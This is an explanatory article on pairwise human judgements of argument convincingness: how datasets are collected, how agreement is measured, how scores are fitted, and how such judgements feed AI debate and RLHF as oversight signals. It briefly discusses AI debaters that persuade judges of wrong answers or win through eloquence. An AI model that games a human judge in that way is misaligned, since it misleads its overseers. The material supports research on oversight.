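# Pairwise human judgements of argument convincingness and their use in overseeing AI systems

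## What is a convincingness judgement, and how could it help to oversee an AI system?

A convincingness judgement is a person's statement of which of two arguments is more convincing. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of natural language processing that finds and ranks arguments, collect these judgements to sort stronger arguments from weaker ones. Some AI safety researchers propose using a similar judgement to train AI systems. Two systems argue in front of a person, and the training process rewards the one the person chooses.

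The version used in argumentation research is simpler. In *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych showed crowd workers pairs of comments from online debate portals and asked which comment in each pair was more convincing. In one pair, both comments say that schools should make physical education mandatory. The first, which is poorly spelled, claims that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from lack of physical activity, and that people are becoming obese. The second says that some children understand nothing except physical education, "especially rich children of rich parents".

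Four of the five workers chose the first comment, and the fifth called it a tie because neither comment cites evidence. One of the four liked the first comment for its statistics. The instructions told workers not to judge the truth of the proposition, so the death toll could count in the comment's favour even if it was wrong.

The two comments argue for the same side by design. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), a study from IBM, also paired arguments from the same side, to limit the influence of annotators' own opinions. Annotators were asked a slightly different question: which argument would most people have preferred? In one pair on violent video games, every annotator chose the claim that children copy the violence in the media they consume over the claim that such games exclude "softer souls". Neither study has an answer key for the underlying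 questions, because whether to ban a game or require a gym class is a matter of policy. Both arguments in a pair, or neither, could be sound.

The two arguments can also support opposing answers to a question of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 such pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns an accident to a supersonic aircraft in 2000. According to the first statement, the aircraft was on a commercial flight and the accident disrupted the market. According to the second, it was on a test flight and the accident showed that supersonic aircraft were not feasible. The first statement is correct. The judge, usually a person and sometimes an AI model, compares the two statements without seeing the correct answer.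 The experimenters know this answer, called the ground truth, and score the judge's choice against it.

### Four questions for one judge

Suppose a judge has never heard of supersonic passenger travel. Before reading anything, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the accident happened on a test flight. She then reads a short debate between two advocates, one for each statement. An experimenter could ask her any of four things.

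- Which argument is more convincing? The one for the test flight, she says. It is better organised and it explains why the engineering was hard.
- Which debater won? The one who argued for the commercial flight. He asked why a test flight would have had passengers on board, and his opponent never replied.
- Which statement is true? Still the test flight, she thinks, though she now puts it at only 55%.
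- Did her belief change? Yes, by 25 percentage points and towards the truth, although the answer she would pick is the same wrong one as before.

These replies are consistent with each other. She can rate the arguments as pieces of reasoning without accepting either conclusion. Who won depends on the rules of the contest, such as whether an unanswered point counts as a loss. What she believes depends on what she knew beforehand as well as what she has just read. An experimenter would count the debate as a failure if they recorded only her final answer, but as a modest success if they recorded her probabilities.

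The word "verdict" refers to two of these replies. After reading a debate, a judge chooses either the answer they believe is correct or the debater they think won. These choices can differ, so it matters which one a study asked for.

Debating platforms asked most of these questions separately before AI researchers needed to. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 198,759 votes on 67,315 debates from the website debate.org. Voters state their position on the topic before and after the debate. They also choose the better debater, or a tie, on conduct, spelling and grammar, convincingness of the arguments, and reliability of the sources. The site converts these four ratings into points, giving convincingness the most weight, and the debater with more points wins. Durmus and Cardie also consider defining the winner as the debater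 who changed more voters' minds. Under either definition, convincingness correlated with winning more than the other three ratings did, so answers to the different questions tend to agree in practice.

Oxford-style debates use only the rival criterion. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studies 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, where the audience votes before and after each debate and the side with the larger gain wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. A side can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. Neither format uses the truth of the motion to decide the winner.

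Experiments on AI debate mostly ask the judge what is true. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people mark claims about COVID-19 as true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after a debate. This let them measure accuracy and change of belief separately. Carro and colleagues used a similar before-and-after design. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), participants read a debate about a detective story and named the suspect they believed guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

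Asking a judge to pick the correct answer also measures how often each debater wins. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instructed the debaters, which were large language models (LLMs), to persuade a judge, and instructed the judge to pick the correct answer. They calculated two measures from the judge's choices. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks that debater's answer, and judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer. Calculating judge accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, so on unsettled questions outside an experiment, only the win rate is available.

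### Why an overseer might compare arguments

People can supervise some tasks by demonstration, as when they label pictures and a system learns to imitate them. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. For a harder group of tasks, a person cannot tell whether even the finished output is right, because it is too complicated to follow or has a flaw too subtle to spot. A long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics would be an example.

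Irving and colleagues suggest that such a person may still be able to assess a criticism. If a second system points out the flaw, the person only has to examine that flaw. If that is also too hard, the first system can explain what is wrong with the criticism, and the two can continue in this way until they disagree about something the person can settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a far stronger program. But another copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove it finds, the first copy can answer, and they can play to the end of the game, when the novice only has to see which side has the higher score.

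Arguments have no scoring rule like the one in Go. The analogy with Go holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which Carro and colleagues define as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which a less capable evaluator oversees a more capable model. The broader definition is more useful for research because experimenters can study the problem now, with a weak model or an uninformed person as the overseer. Any judgement used to reward, select or reject a system's output is an oversight signal.

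### The debate protocol

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of debate in five steps. In their running example, two agents named Alice and Bob debate a question about a holiday.

1. Both agents receive a question: where should I go on vacation?
2. Each agent states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They choose their own answers and may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
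4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The training process rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so each agent's whole aim is to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge in this example changes her mind twice. Bali sounds warmer, then the passport rules it out, then the expedited service makes it possible again. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to end when one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when she feels ready to decide. The judge sees a single sequence of objections and replies instead of a full comparison of Alaska with Bali. An agent that abandons its line of argument loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska.

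For step 4 they suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This standard includes truth, so a judge has to form a view on what is true before she can decide who won. If she goes by eloquence instead, the training process cannot distinguish her verdict from one that followed the instruction.

Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues would train a second model, a reward predictor, to imitate the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give the user an answer without a debate. The verdicts still influence that answer because they shaped which answers the system learned to give.

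In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, which made it hard to test a method meant for systems stronger than their judges. Irving and colleagues proposed creating an information asymmetry by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better. In a game they built for human players, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters argue about which animal it shows, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge.

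*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a protocol that later experiments adapted. Two debaters argue over a question about a science fiction story that they can read but the judge cannot. The experimenters assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, rather than letting them choose. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns writing at most 750 characters each, and up to 250 of a debater's characters can be verified quotations. On average, a round can reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

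Their judge gives a probability for each answer at every turn and decides when to stop. Her score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is her final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. If she stops immediately at 50%, she scores −1. If she continues for two rounds and ends at 80% on the correct answer, she scores about −0.42, but if she ends at 80% on the wrong answer, she scores about −2.42. Over many debates, she scores best by reporting what she believes, and the small penalty per round discourages her from continuing until she has seen the whole story.

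Some later studies did not use a hidden text. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and people with no expertise in the topic as judges, relying on the general gap in capability between them. This is closer to the situation that worries people about future systems, but it is harder to interpret because the experimenters cannot say exactly what information the debaters have that the judge lacks.

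### Consultancy and ordinary human feedback

Experimenters need a version of debate with only one debater to find out what the second contributes. Michael and colleagues called theirs consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and a coin toss decides whether it is the correct one. The judge sees both answers, questions the consultant, and then decides between them. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge would get as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. Khan and colleagues likewise gave consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, the same as if she chose between two debaters at random.

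Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI assistants. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF and debate therefore both end with a person choosing between alternatives, but she compares different things. In RLHF she compares whole answers and has to find any subtle errors herself. Liu and colleagues note that her preference may reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with her own views. In debate she compares the cases for two answers after an opponent has had a chance to attack each of them, so errors are searched for by a system that gains by finding them. She still has to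 recognise an error when the opponent points it out.

Consultancy is only a rough stand-in for RLHF, because real assistants aren't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, and people giving feedback usually see more than one response. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that is evidence that adding an opponent to a lone adviser helps them. It is weaker evidence about whether debate would train a more truthful model than consultancy would, partly because these experiments leave out step 5. Carro and colleagues, for instance, compared their judges' verdicts with the ground truth but did not train any model on them.

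## How are pairwise judgements of arguments collected?

The two comments about physical education come from UKPConvArg1, a collection of about 16,000 argument pairs that Habernal and Gurevych released in 2016. Researchers still use it. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, draws on 11,650 of its pairs. To produce those 11,650 labels from raw web comments, Habernal and Gurevych had to decide what to show people, what to ask them and whose answers to keep. Later researchers made some of these decisions differently, so labels from different collections don't mean quite the same thing.

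### UKPConvArg1 from start to finish

Habernal and Gurevych needed texts that were certainly arguments, that addressed a known question from a known side, and that they could legally republish. They found them on two debate portals, createdebate.com and procon.org. They kept debates with at least 25 direct answers of 10 to 110 words and excluded silly ones such as Superman against Batman, which left 16. They count each side of a debate as a separate topic, making 32 topics.

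The researchers drew 25 to 35 comments at random from each topic and paired every comment with every other comment from that topic. A topic with n comments gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 33 comments produce 528. Across all topics, there were 16,927 pairs. They shuffled the order within each pair so that people who habitually clicked the first option would not favour any particular argument.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the question, the side and the two comments. They chose the more convincing comment or rated the two equally convincing, and had to give a reason of 30 to 140 characters. The instructions asked them to be objective and told them not to judge truth or express their own position. Five workers judged each pair. About 3,900 people took part over six weeks. The work cost $5,520 including pilot studies, or roughly 6.5 cents per judgement.

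Workers could also say where they stood on the topic. Two thirds had no view, 20% shared the view that the comments defended and 14% opposed it. Habernal and Gurevych conclude that there should be no systematic bias. The workers weren't mostly on one side, but the figures don't show whether those who held a view judged differently from those who didn't.

Some of the five workers who vote on a pair may be careless, so Habernal and Gurevych used MACE, an algorithm that estimates the labels and the workers' reliability together. It assumes that each pair has one true label, and that a worker either reports that label or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. MACE starts from a rough guess at the labels, estimates how often each worker reports them, gives the reliable workers more weight, re-estimates the labels and repeats until the estimates stabilise.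 It has no known correct labels to check against, so a worker gets a high reliability score by agreeing with other workers who have high scores.

The assumption that each item has one true label is reasonable when people are marking the nouns in a sentence, but it needs justification when they are judging convincingness. If most of the crowd finds statistics convincing, the algorithm will rate a careful reader who doesn't as an unreliable worker.

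Habernal and Gurevych allowed only workers in the United States with at least 96% of their past work accepted to take part. They read the written reasons, paying most attention to workers with low MACE scores, and rejected 1,161 judgements from people who had pasted the same reason repeatedly, restated the arguments, argued their own case or written nonsense. They then dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels, as estimated by MACE, which left 16,081. They also removed the 3,289 pairs labelled "equally convincing", about a fifth of those remaining. Finally, they removed about 1,100 pairs that contradicted the rest by forming cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

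The remaining 11,650 pairs (69% of the original number) are those where the crowd had a fairly clear preference that also fitted into a single ranking. A program trained on them is given no examples of ties, although ties were common in the original data.

### What the IBM pairs changed

Toledo and colleagues commissioned 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from members of debating clubs and people attending IBM's experiments. The arguments were for and against positions on eleven subjects, such as flu vaccination and autonomous cars. Annotators first rated each argument by itself. The researchers then drew about 14,000 pairs at random from those that met three conditions: annotators largely agreed about which side each argument was on, the two ratings were at least 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lengths differed by no more than 20%. Between 15 and 17 annotators judged each pair.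 For training, the researchers kept the 9,100 pairs in which at least 70% of annotators agreed on the winner.

The limit on length made length a weaker predictor of the crowd's choice. Toledo and colleagues found that always picking the longer argument matched the crowd's choice in 76% of the cleaned UKPConvArg1 pairs but only 55% of the IBM pairs. The better of Habernal and Gurevych's two 2016 classifiers used tens of thousands of linguistic features and reached 78% on the same UKPConvArg1 pairs. The length rule does almost as well, so the 78% doesn't show that the classifier understood arguments.

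A longer comment often contains more reasons and facts, and a reader may be right to prefer it for that. Matching the lengths removes this legitimate advantage along with any advantage from padding.

Both collections pair arguments from the same side, so judges can't simply choose the side they agree with. But this leaves out the comparison that matters most for AI debate, where the judge chooses between opposing answers. *Are You Convinced?* (Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019), by another IBM team, includes both kinds of pair. It collected judgements on pairs of evidence sentences from Wikipedia, and in 2,622 of its 5,697 final pairs the sentences support opposite sides. In one pair about legalising same-sex marriage, one sentence is about the California Supreme Court overturning a ban, and the other is about a Senate candidate's pledge to support a constitutional amendment against such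 marriages. The crowd preferred the sentence about the court ruling. It may well be the stronger evidence, but the judges' own views of same-sex marriage could also have determined their choice.

### Wording and ties

Toledo and colleagues asked which argument most people would prefer. This discourages annotators from reporting their own taste, but requires them to guess everyone else's. An annotator who spots a fallacy might still choose the fallacious argument because she expects most people to miss it. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) instead asked people which text they themselves found more convincing. People who answer this question honestly report their own idiosyncratic reactions, so they have less reason to agree with each other.

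Gleize and colleagues asked annotators which piece of evidence they would rather use in a conversation and, immediately afterwards, which was more convincing. The two answers can also differ, since someone might avoid using a convincing statistic if she can't explain where it came from.

It is hard to tell from these studies how much the wording of the question matters in practice, because they also differ in their arguments. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), 936 crowd workers compared political statements in two tasks, one asking which statement was more left-wing and the other which was more right-wing. If wording has no effect, the two sets of answers should be mirror images. Researchers could run the same test for convincingness by asking half of the judges which argument is more convincing and the other half which is less convincing.

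Judges can also compare speakers in whole debates instead of single arguments. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), judges read two debates on the same topic, chose between two speakers who defended the same position, one from each debate, and rated their confidence. This keeps the same-side rule and lets judges see how each speaker handles an opponent, but a speaker may look better only because the opponent was weak.

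Researchers also differ on whether to allow ties. Habernal and Gurevych allowed them, as did Chen and Eger, while Gleize and colleagues told their annotators to be decisive. A judge who sees no difference but has to choose will either reveal a slight preference she was barely aware of or click at random, and researchers can't tell which from a single answer. A tie option avoids this, but it also gives a tired worker an answer that requires no thought. In UKPConvArg1, workers were less consistent across pairs when they called two arguments equal than when they named a winner. That could be because workers chose "equal" both when the arguments seemed equally good and when they couldn't tell which was better.

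### Keeping out careless judges

Habernal and Gurevych caught careless workers mainly by reading what they wrote. Later studies include questions with known answers. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) examined which styles of argument about climate change people find most convincing. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open language model, wrote the arguments, and ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair for 40 cents per judgement. The researchers added 10% more pairs as controls, each containing an ordinary argument and a similar-looking one that was evidently weak or invalid. They discarded all the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of the control pairs they saw, or who saw none. They recruited only workers with long records and the platform's "master" status, and showed the arguments as images so that workers could not easily paste the text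 into a program.

Chen and Eger had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rewrite arguments to be more or less emotional, and checked whether people's choices changed. Reactions to tone depend on command of the language, so apart from four students, they recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom and native German speakers in Germany through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Applicants rated their own proficiency again, and those whose answers didn't match their profiles could not take part. The researchers also hid checks inside the arguments, such as an instruction to select the answer whose number equals three minus two. They excluded the 38% of crowd workers who failed at least two of the three checks, and recruited more until each set of pairs had five judges.

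Failure rates on attention checks vary widely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used people to check a language model's judgements of arguments. Of its 310 Prolific participants, 292 passed two checks that paired a highly ranked argument with a deliberately spoiled one. The study accepted only participants with an approval rating of at least 99% and paid a bonus for passing. It showed every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position would cancel out.

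These checks are all easy. They catch people who aren't reading, but someone can pass them without being able to judge between two good arguments or find a subtle flaw in one. Language models can now read pictures and do simple sums, so a worker who hands the task to a model would probably pass too.

Some screening also selects directly for agreement among annotators. Toledo and colleagues took some of their test questions from pairs on which at least 90% of annotators had already agreed. They removed people who failed 30% or more of the test questions or whose agreement with other annotators was very low. This is sensible if those people were inattentive, but it can also remove attentive people with unusual standards.

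Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, asked workers to assess the reasons that language models give for preferring one argument to another. Workers first judged whether a reason criticised the rejected argument. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.17 among ordinary workers with good records and 0.82 among workers who had passed a qualifying test. On whether the reason contained anything new, the test raised agreement only from 0.18 to 0.31. Training and selection help much more when a question has a fairly definite answer than when it calls for a judgement of degree.

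### What an agreement coefficient measures

Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs and make the same choice in 70 of them. If each judge picks the first argument half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Now suppose both judges pick the first argument 80% of the time out of habit. The chance that they agree without reading anything is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same 70 matches then give κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but in the second the shared habit accounts for almost all of it.

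Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of judges. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with what would be expected by chance, and it works even when each judge has seen only some of the pairs. The studies report the following values.

| Study | Judges per pair | Tie allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | 15–17 | No | Cohen's kappa 0.42 |
| Gleize and colleagues | 10 | No | Cohen's kappa 0.33 |
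| Breum and colleagues | 10 | No | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Elaraby and colleagues (reasons given by models) | 3 | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha 0.56 |
| Chen and Eger | 5 | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36–0.61, for the two judges who agreed most |

When annotators pick each of two options equally often, a kappa of 0.42 means that two annotators agree on about 71% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.33 means about 67%. On the task of Gleize and colleagues, in-house expert annotators agreed only slightly more than crowd annotators, with a kappa of 0.38.

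These agreement values depend as much on the choice of pairs as on the judges. In a trial by Elaraby and colleagues, workers agreed perfectly on five pairs of reasons that differed greatly in length and detail, but with the same instructions, alpha was 0.55 on five pairs of similar length. Toledo and colleagues excluded pairs with close ratings before collecting comparisons, which must have raised their kappa.

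Chen and Eger's range needs more care, because it describes only the two judges who agreed most in each set of five. They also report that at least three of the five gave the same answer for 78% of pairs, but this would happen for 63% of pairs if all five chose at random among the three options. The share of pairs on which all five agreed is more informative. It was 10%, compared with about 1% expected from random choices.

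In their pilot study, Habernal and Gurevych found that the highest-ranked worker on each pair matched the estimated label 93.5% of the time. They reported this figure instead of an agreement coefficient because other researchers had questioned whether the usual coefficients suit crowdsourcing. The figure is partly circular, since that worker's heavily weighted vote had helped to determine the label.

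Even a very high agreement coefficient does not show that the preferred argument is sound, because it measures only how far judges agree with each other. Suppose an argument cites an invented death toll and none of the ten judges can check it. All ten may still prefer that argument, which would raise the coefficient. Adding judges averages out their independent mistakes but not the mistakes they share. Low agreement is just as uninformative about soundness, because judges should split between two equally sound arguments.

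### Comparing two arguments or rating one

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to show people a single argument and ask how good it is. Habernal and Gurevych rejected this because they thought the score would depend too much on the reader's beliefs and background. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) also supports pairwise comparison, on the grounds that it takes less mental effort than ranking a whole set of arguments.

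Unusually, Toledo and colleagues collected both single ratings and pairwise judgements of the same arguments. For the single ratings, they asked annotators whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stood in a speech on the topic, and scored each argument by the share who said yes. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.10 for single ratings and 0.42 for pairs.

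Part of that gap arises because a yes-or-no question leaves each annotator to decide what is good enough, so two people who would rank the arguments identically can still give different answers. Another part comes from the study's design. The pairs had a built-in difference in quality, and the researchers screened annotators of pairs by their judgements of quality, but screened annotators of single arguments mainly by whether they could tell which side an argument was on.

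Pairwise judgements also look more repeatable than single ratings, though the difference is smaller than it appears from the published correlations. The researchers had 500 pairs judged again a few months later, and the share of annotators choosing a given argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single ratings, they split the existing annotators into two groups, whose scores correlated at 0.53. But each group had as few as seven people, while about sixteen had judged each pair. The standard correction for splitting a group in half would raise 0.53 to about 0.69. The 500 pairs were also sampled from those on which annotators had largely agreed the first time.

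Other studies of single ratings have found similarly weak agreement. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten annotators answered the same question about recommending an argument to a friend. Their average kappa was only 0.12, even though they came from a group of 600 chosen for their reliability in earlier tasks. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), correlations between annotators on rating tasks ranged from 0.285 to 0.390, and an earlier study that it cites found 0.25 for ratings of convincingness. These correlations can't be compared exactly with kappa scores.

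The main reason to collect single ratings is that they take less work. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of arguments, while the number of pairs grows with its square. Toledo and colleagues collected 879 arguments for the claim that social media does more harm than good. Rating them takes 879 tasks per annotator, whereas comparing every pair would take 385,881.

Annotators don't have to compare every pair. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, combined selective sampling of pairs with a statistical model that infers the scores, and report savings of up to 93%. Their dataset covers 1,271 arguments on 20 topics with 13,952 pairs, while a complete set would have needed roughly 40,000. Another option is to combine pairwise ranking with direct scoring. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation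 with Bounded Support*, found that this hybrid came closer to the ground truth with much less work from annotators, though they did not study arguments.

Individual ratings, which are cheaper to collect, may be good enough when two arguments are far apart in convincingness. In the IBM data, the argument with the higher individual rating won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84% of pairs whose ratings differed by more than 0.5. Toledo and colleagues therefore suggest saving the more expensive comparisons for arguments with similar ratings. This seems right, but their data can't confirm it because they left out every pair whose ratings differed by less than 0.2. The main question about sensitivity is whether people can reliably tell close arguments apart by comparing them when they can't do so by rating them.

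Unlike a rating, a pairwise comparison shows only which of two arguments is better, not whether either is good. For *I understand your perspective* (2026), annotators read a post with a human reply and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and said separately whether they agreed with each, so they could accept both or reject both. If judges can only pick a winner and their choices are used to reward AI systems, the better of two bad arguments is still rewarded.

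## How do many comparisons become a score or a reward?

Each comparison covers only two arguments. To rank all the arguments on a topic, or to reward an AI debater, researchers have to combine many comparisons into numbers. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive number p, called its strength, and sets the chance that item i beats item j as follows:

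P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose judges preferred argument A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 6 of 10, and nobody compared A with C. If C has a strength of 1, B's strength must be 1.5, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6, and A's must be 3.5, because 3.5/(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.7. The model then predicts that A would beat C with probability 3.5/(3.5 + 1), or about 0.78. The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling all three would leave them unchanged.

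These strengths fit both results exactly, but an exact fit is rarely possible once there are more comparisons. Suppose judges now compare A with C and split 5 to 5. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, so the usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Here they are 1.5 for A and 1 each for B and C. B and C are equal, even though B won their direct contest, because each won 9 of its 20 comparisons. When judges compare every pair equally often, the model always ranks items by total wins. The model is more useful than a count of wins when some pairs are missing, because it then accounts for the strength of each item's opponents.

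The basic model can't score an argument that wins every comparison, because that argument's best-fitting strength is infinite. Gienapp and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary argument with one win and one loss against each real one. They also allow ties, using an extension in which a judge notices a difference between two arguments only if it exceeds some margin. If that margin corresponds to a strength ratio of 1.5, two equally strong arguments tie 20% of the time and each wins 40% of the time.

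Whole styles of argument can be scored as well as single arguments. Breum and colleagues estimated strengths for styles of argument about climate change, counting each comparison between, for example, a factual argument and an appeal to trust as a contest between those two styles. Factual knowledge scored well above the other styles. They fitted the model only to pairs on which at least 80% of judges agreed. The ranking hardly changed with other thresholds, but leaving out close contests probably exaggerates the differences in strength.

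### Cycles and orderings

No set of strengths can represent a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 7 to 3. The first two results require A to be stronger than C, and the third requires the opposite. The best-fitting strengths are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair instead of 7 to 3.

Careful answers can cause cycles as well as careless ones. Three judges might rank three arguments A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

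Habernal and Gurevych tested whether "more convincing than" behaves like an ordering. For each topic, they built a graph with a point for each argument and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. They added the arrows one at a time and discarded any that completed a cycle. An average topic had about 400 pairs with a clear winner. When they began with the pairs that had the most reliable votes, the first cycle appeared after 199 pairs, and they discarded 35. When they began with the least reliable, the first cycle appeared after 37 pairs, and they discarded 60. When they included ties, they had to discard 132 of about 500 pairs, even with the most reliable first.

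Habernal and Gurevych's results suggest that fewer than a tenth of the clear preferences conflict with the rest, and that unreliable votes cause many of the conflicts. They also conclude that convincingness has the properties of a strict total order if ties are not allowed, meaning that all the arguments on a topic can be ranked from least to most convincing. This is a little too strong, because the remaining pairs form an ordering only after the procedure removed every pair that didn't fit. Habernal and Gurevych call the ordering a working hypothesis, and Gienapp and colleagues could find no earlier evidence for it.

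Toledo and colleagues ran a simpler test on the IBM pairs. They found 892 sets of three arguments in which annotators had compared all three pairs, and 96.2% of these sets contained no cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 75%. But cycles should be rare in these sets, because the researchers had selected pairs whose individual ratings were at least 0.2 apart, so the highest-rated and lowest-rated arguments in each set differed by at least 0.4.

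Both tests use the crowd's combined choice on each pair. Habernal and Gurevych's workers each judged an average of about 22 of the nearly 17,000 pairs, so the results provide little evidence about whether any one person's preferences form an ordering.

### Ranking with PageRank

Habernal and Gurevych turned their graphs into rankings with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. This gave each of their 1,052 arguments a score. PageRank models a reader who starts at a random argument and keeps following arrows from winner to loser, occasionally jumping to a random argument. An argument's score is the share of her time that she spends there. She spends most time at arguments that lose often, so a higher score means a less convincing argument. Losing to a weak argument raises the score more than losing to a strong one, because she visits the weak argument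 more often and has fewer arrows to follow from it. She can follow a tie in either direction.

PageRank doesn't model how judges choose, so its scores don't imply a particular chance that one argument beats another. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, an argument with strength 3.5 has a 78% chance of beating one with strength 1. Gienapp and colleagues also point out that cycles can distort the PageRank ranking by trapping the imaginary reader in one part of the graph.

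### Learning scores from few or unreliable labels

*Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) replaced PageRank with a statistical model of the judges' choices. Each argument has a convincingness score f. Each time a judge reads an argument, the model adds a random error to f, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The judge prefers the argument with the higher total. The chance that argument i beats argument j is then Φ((fᵢ − fⱼ)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring argument wins 76% of the time; if they differ by 2, it wins 92% of the time. The model is very close to Bradley–Terry, which uses a slightly different curve.

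The main addition is that an argument's score, f, depends on its text. Simpson and Gurevych described each argument by about 32,000 linguistic features, such as word choice, punctuation and spelling, and by 300 numbers that summarise the meanings of its words. They assumed that similar texts are about equally convincing, and expressed this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each comparison therefore changes the estimates for similar arguments as well as for the two the judge read. The method, called Gaussian process preference learning, can also score an argument that nobody has compared with another.

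The method also estimates how uncertain each score is. With few labels, the scores stay close to their starting assumptions instead of becoming extreme, and contradictory or undecided labels make the predictions less confident. In one invented example, two chains of preferences implied that one argument was better than another, and a single label implied the reverse. The method gave more weight to the two chains, while PageRank scored both arguments highly.

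Simpson and Gurevych tested the method on the UKPConvArg1 data, training on 31 topics and predicting the crowd's preferences on the remaining topic. They used both the cleaned labels and a noisy set with one worker's answer per pair, including ties and contradictions. The table compares methods that used the same text features. Accuracy is the share of pairs predicted correctly, and rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking.

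| Method | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, noisy labels | Rank correlation, clean | Rank correlation, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based classifier from 2016 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Neural network from 2016 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Same model of choices, no Gaussian process | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process preference learning | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

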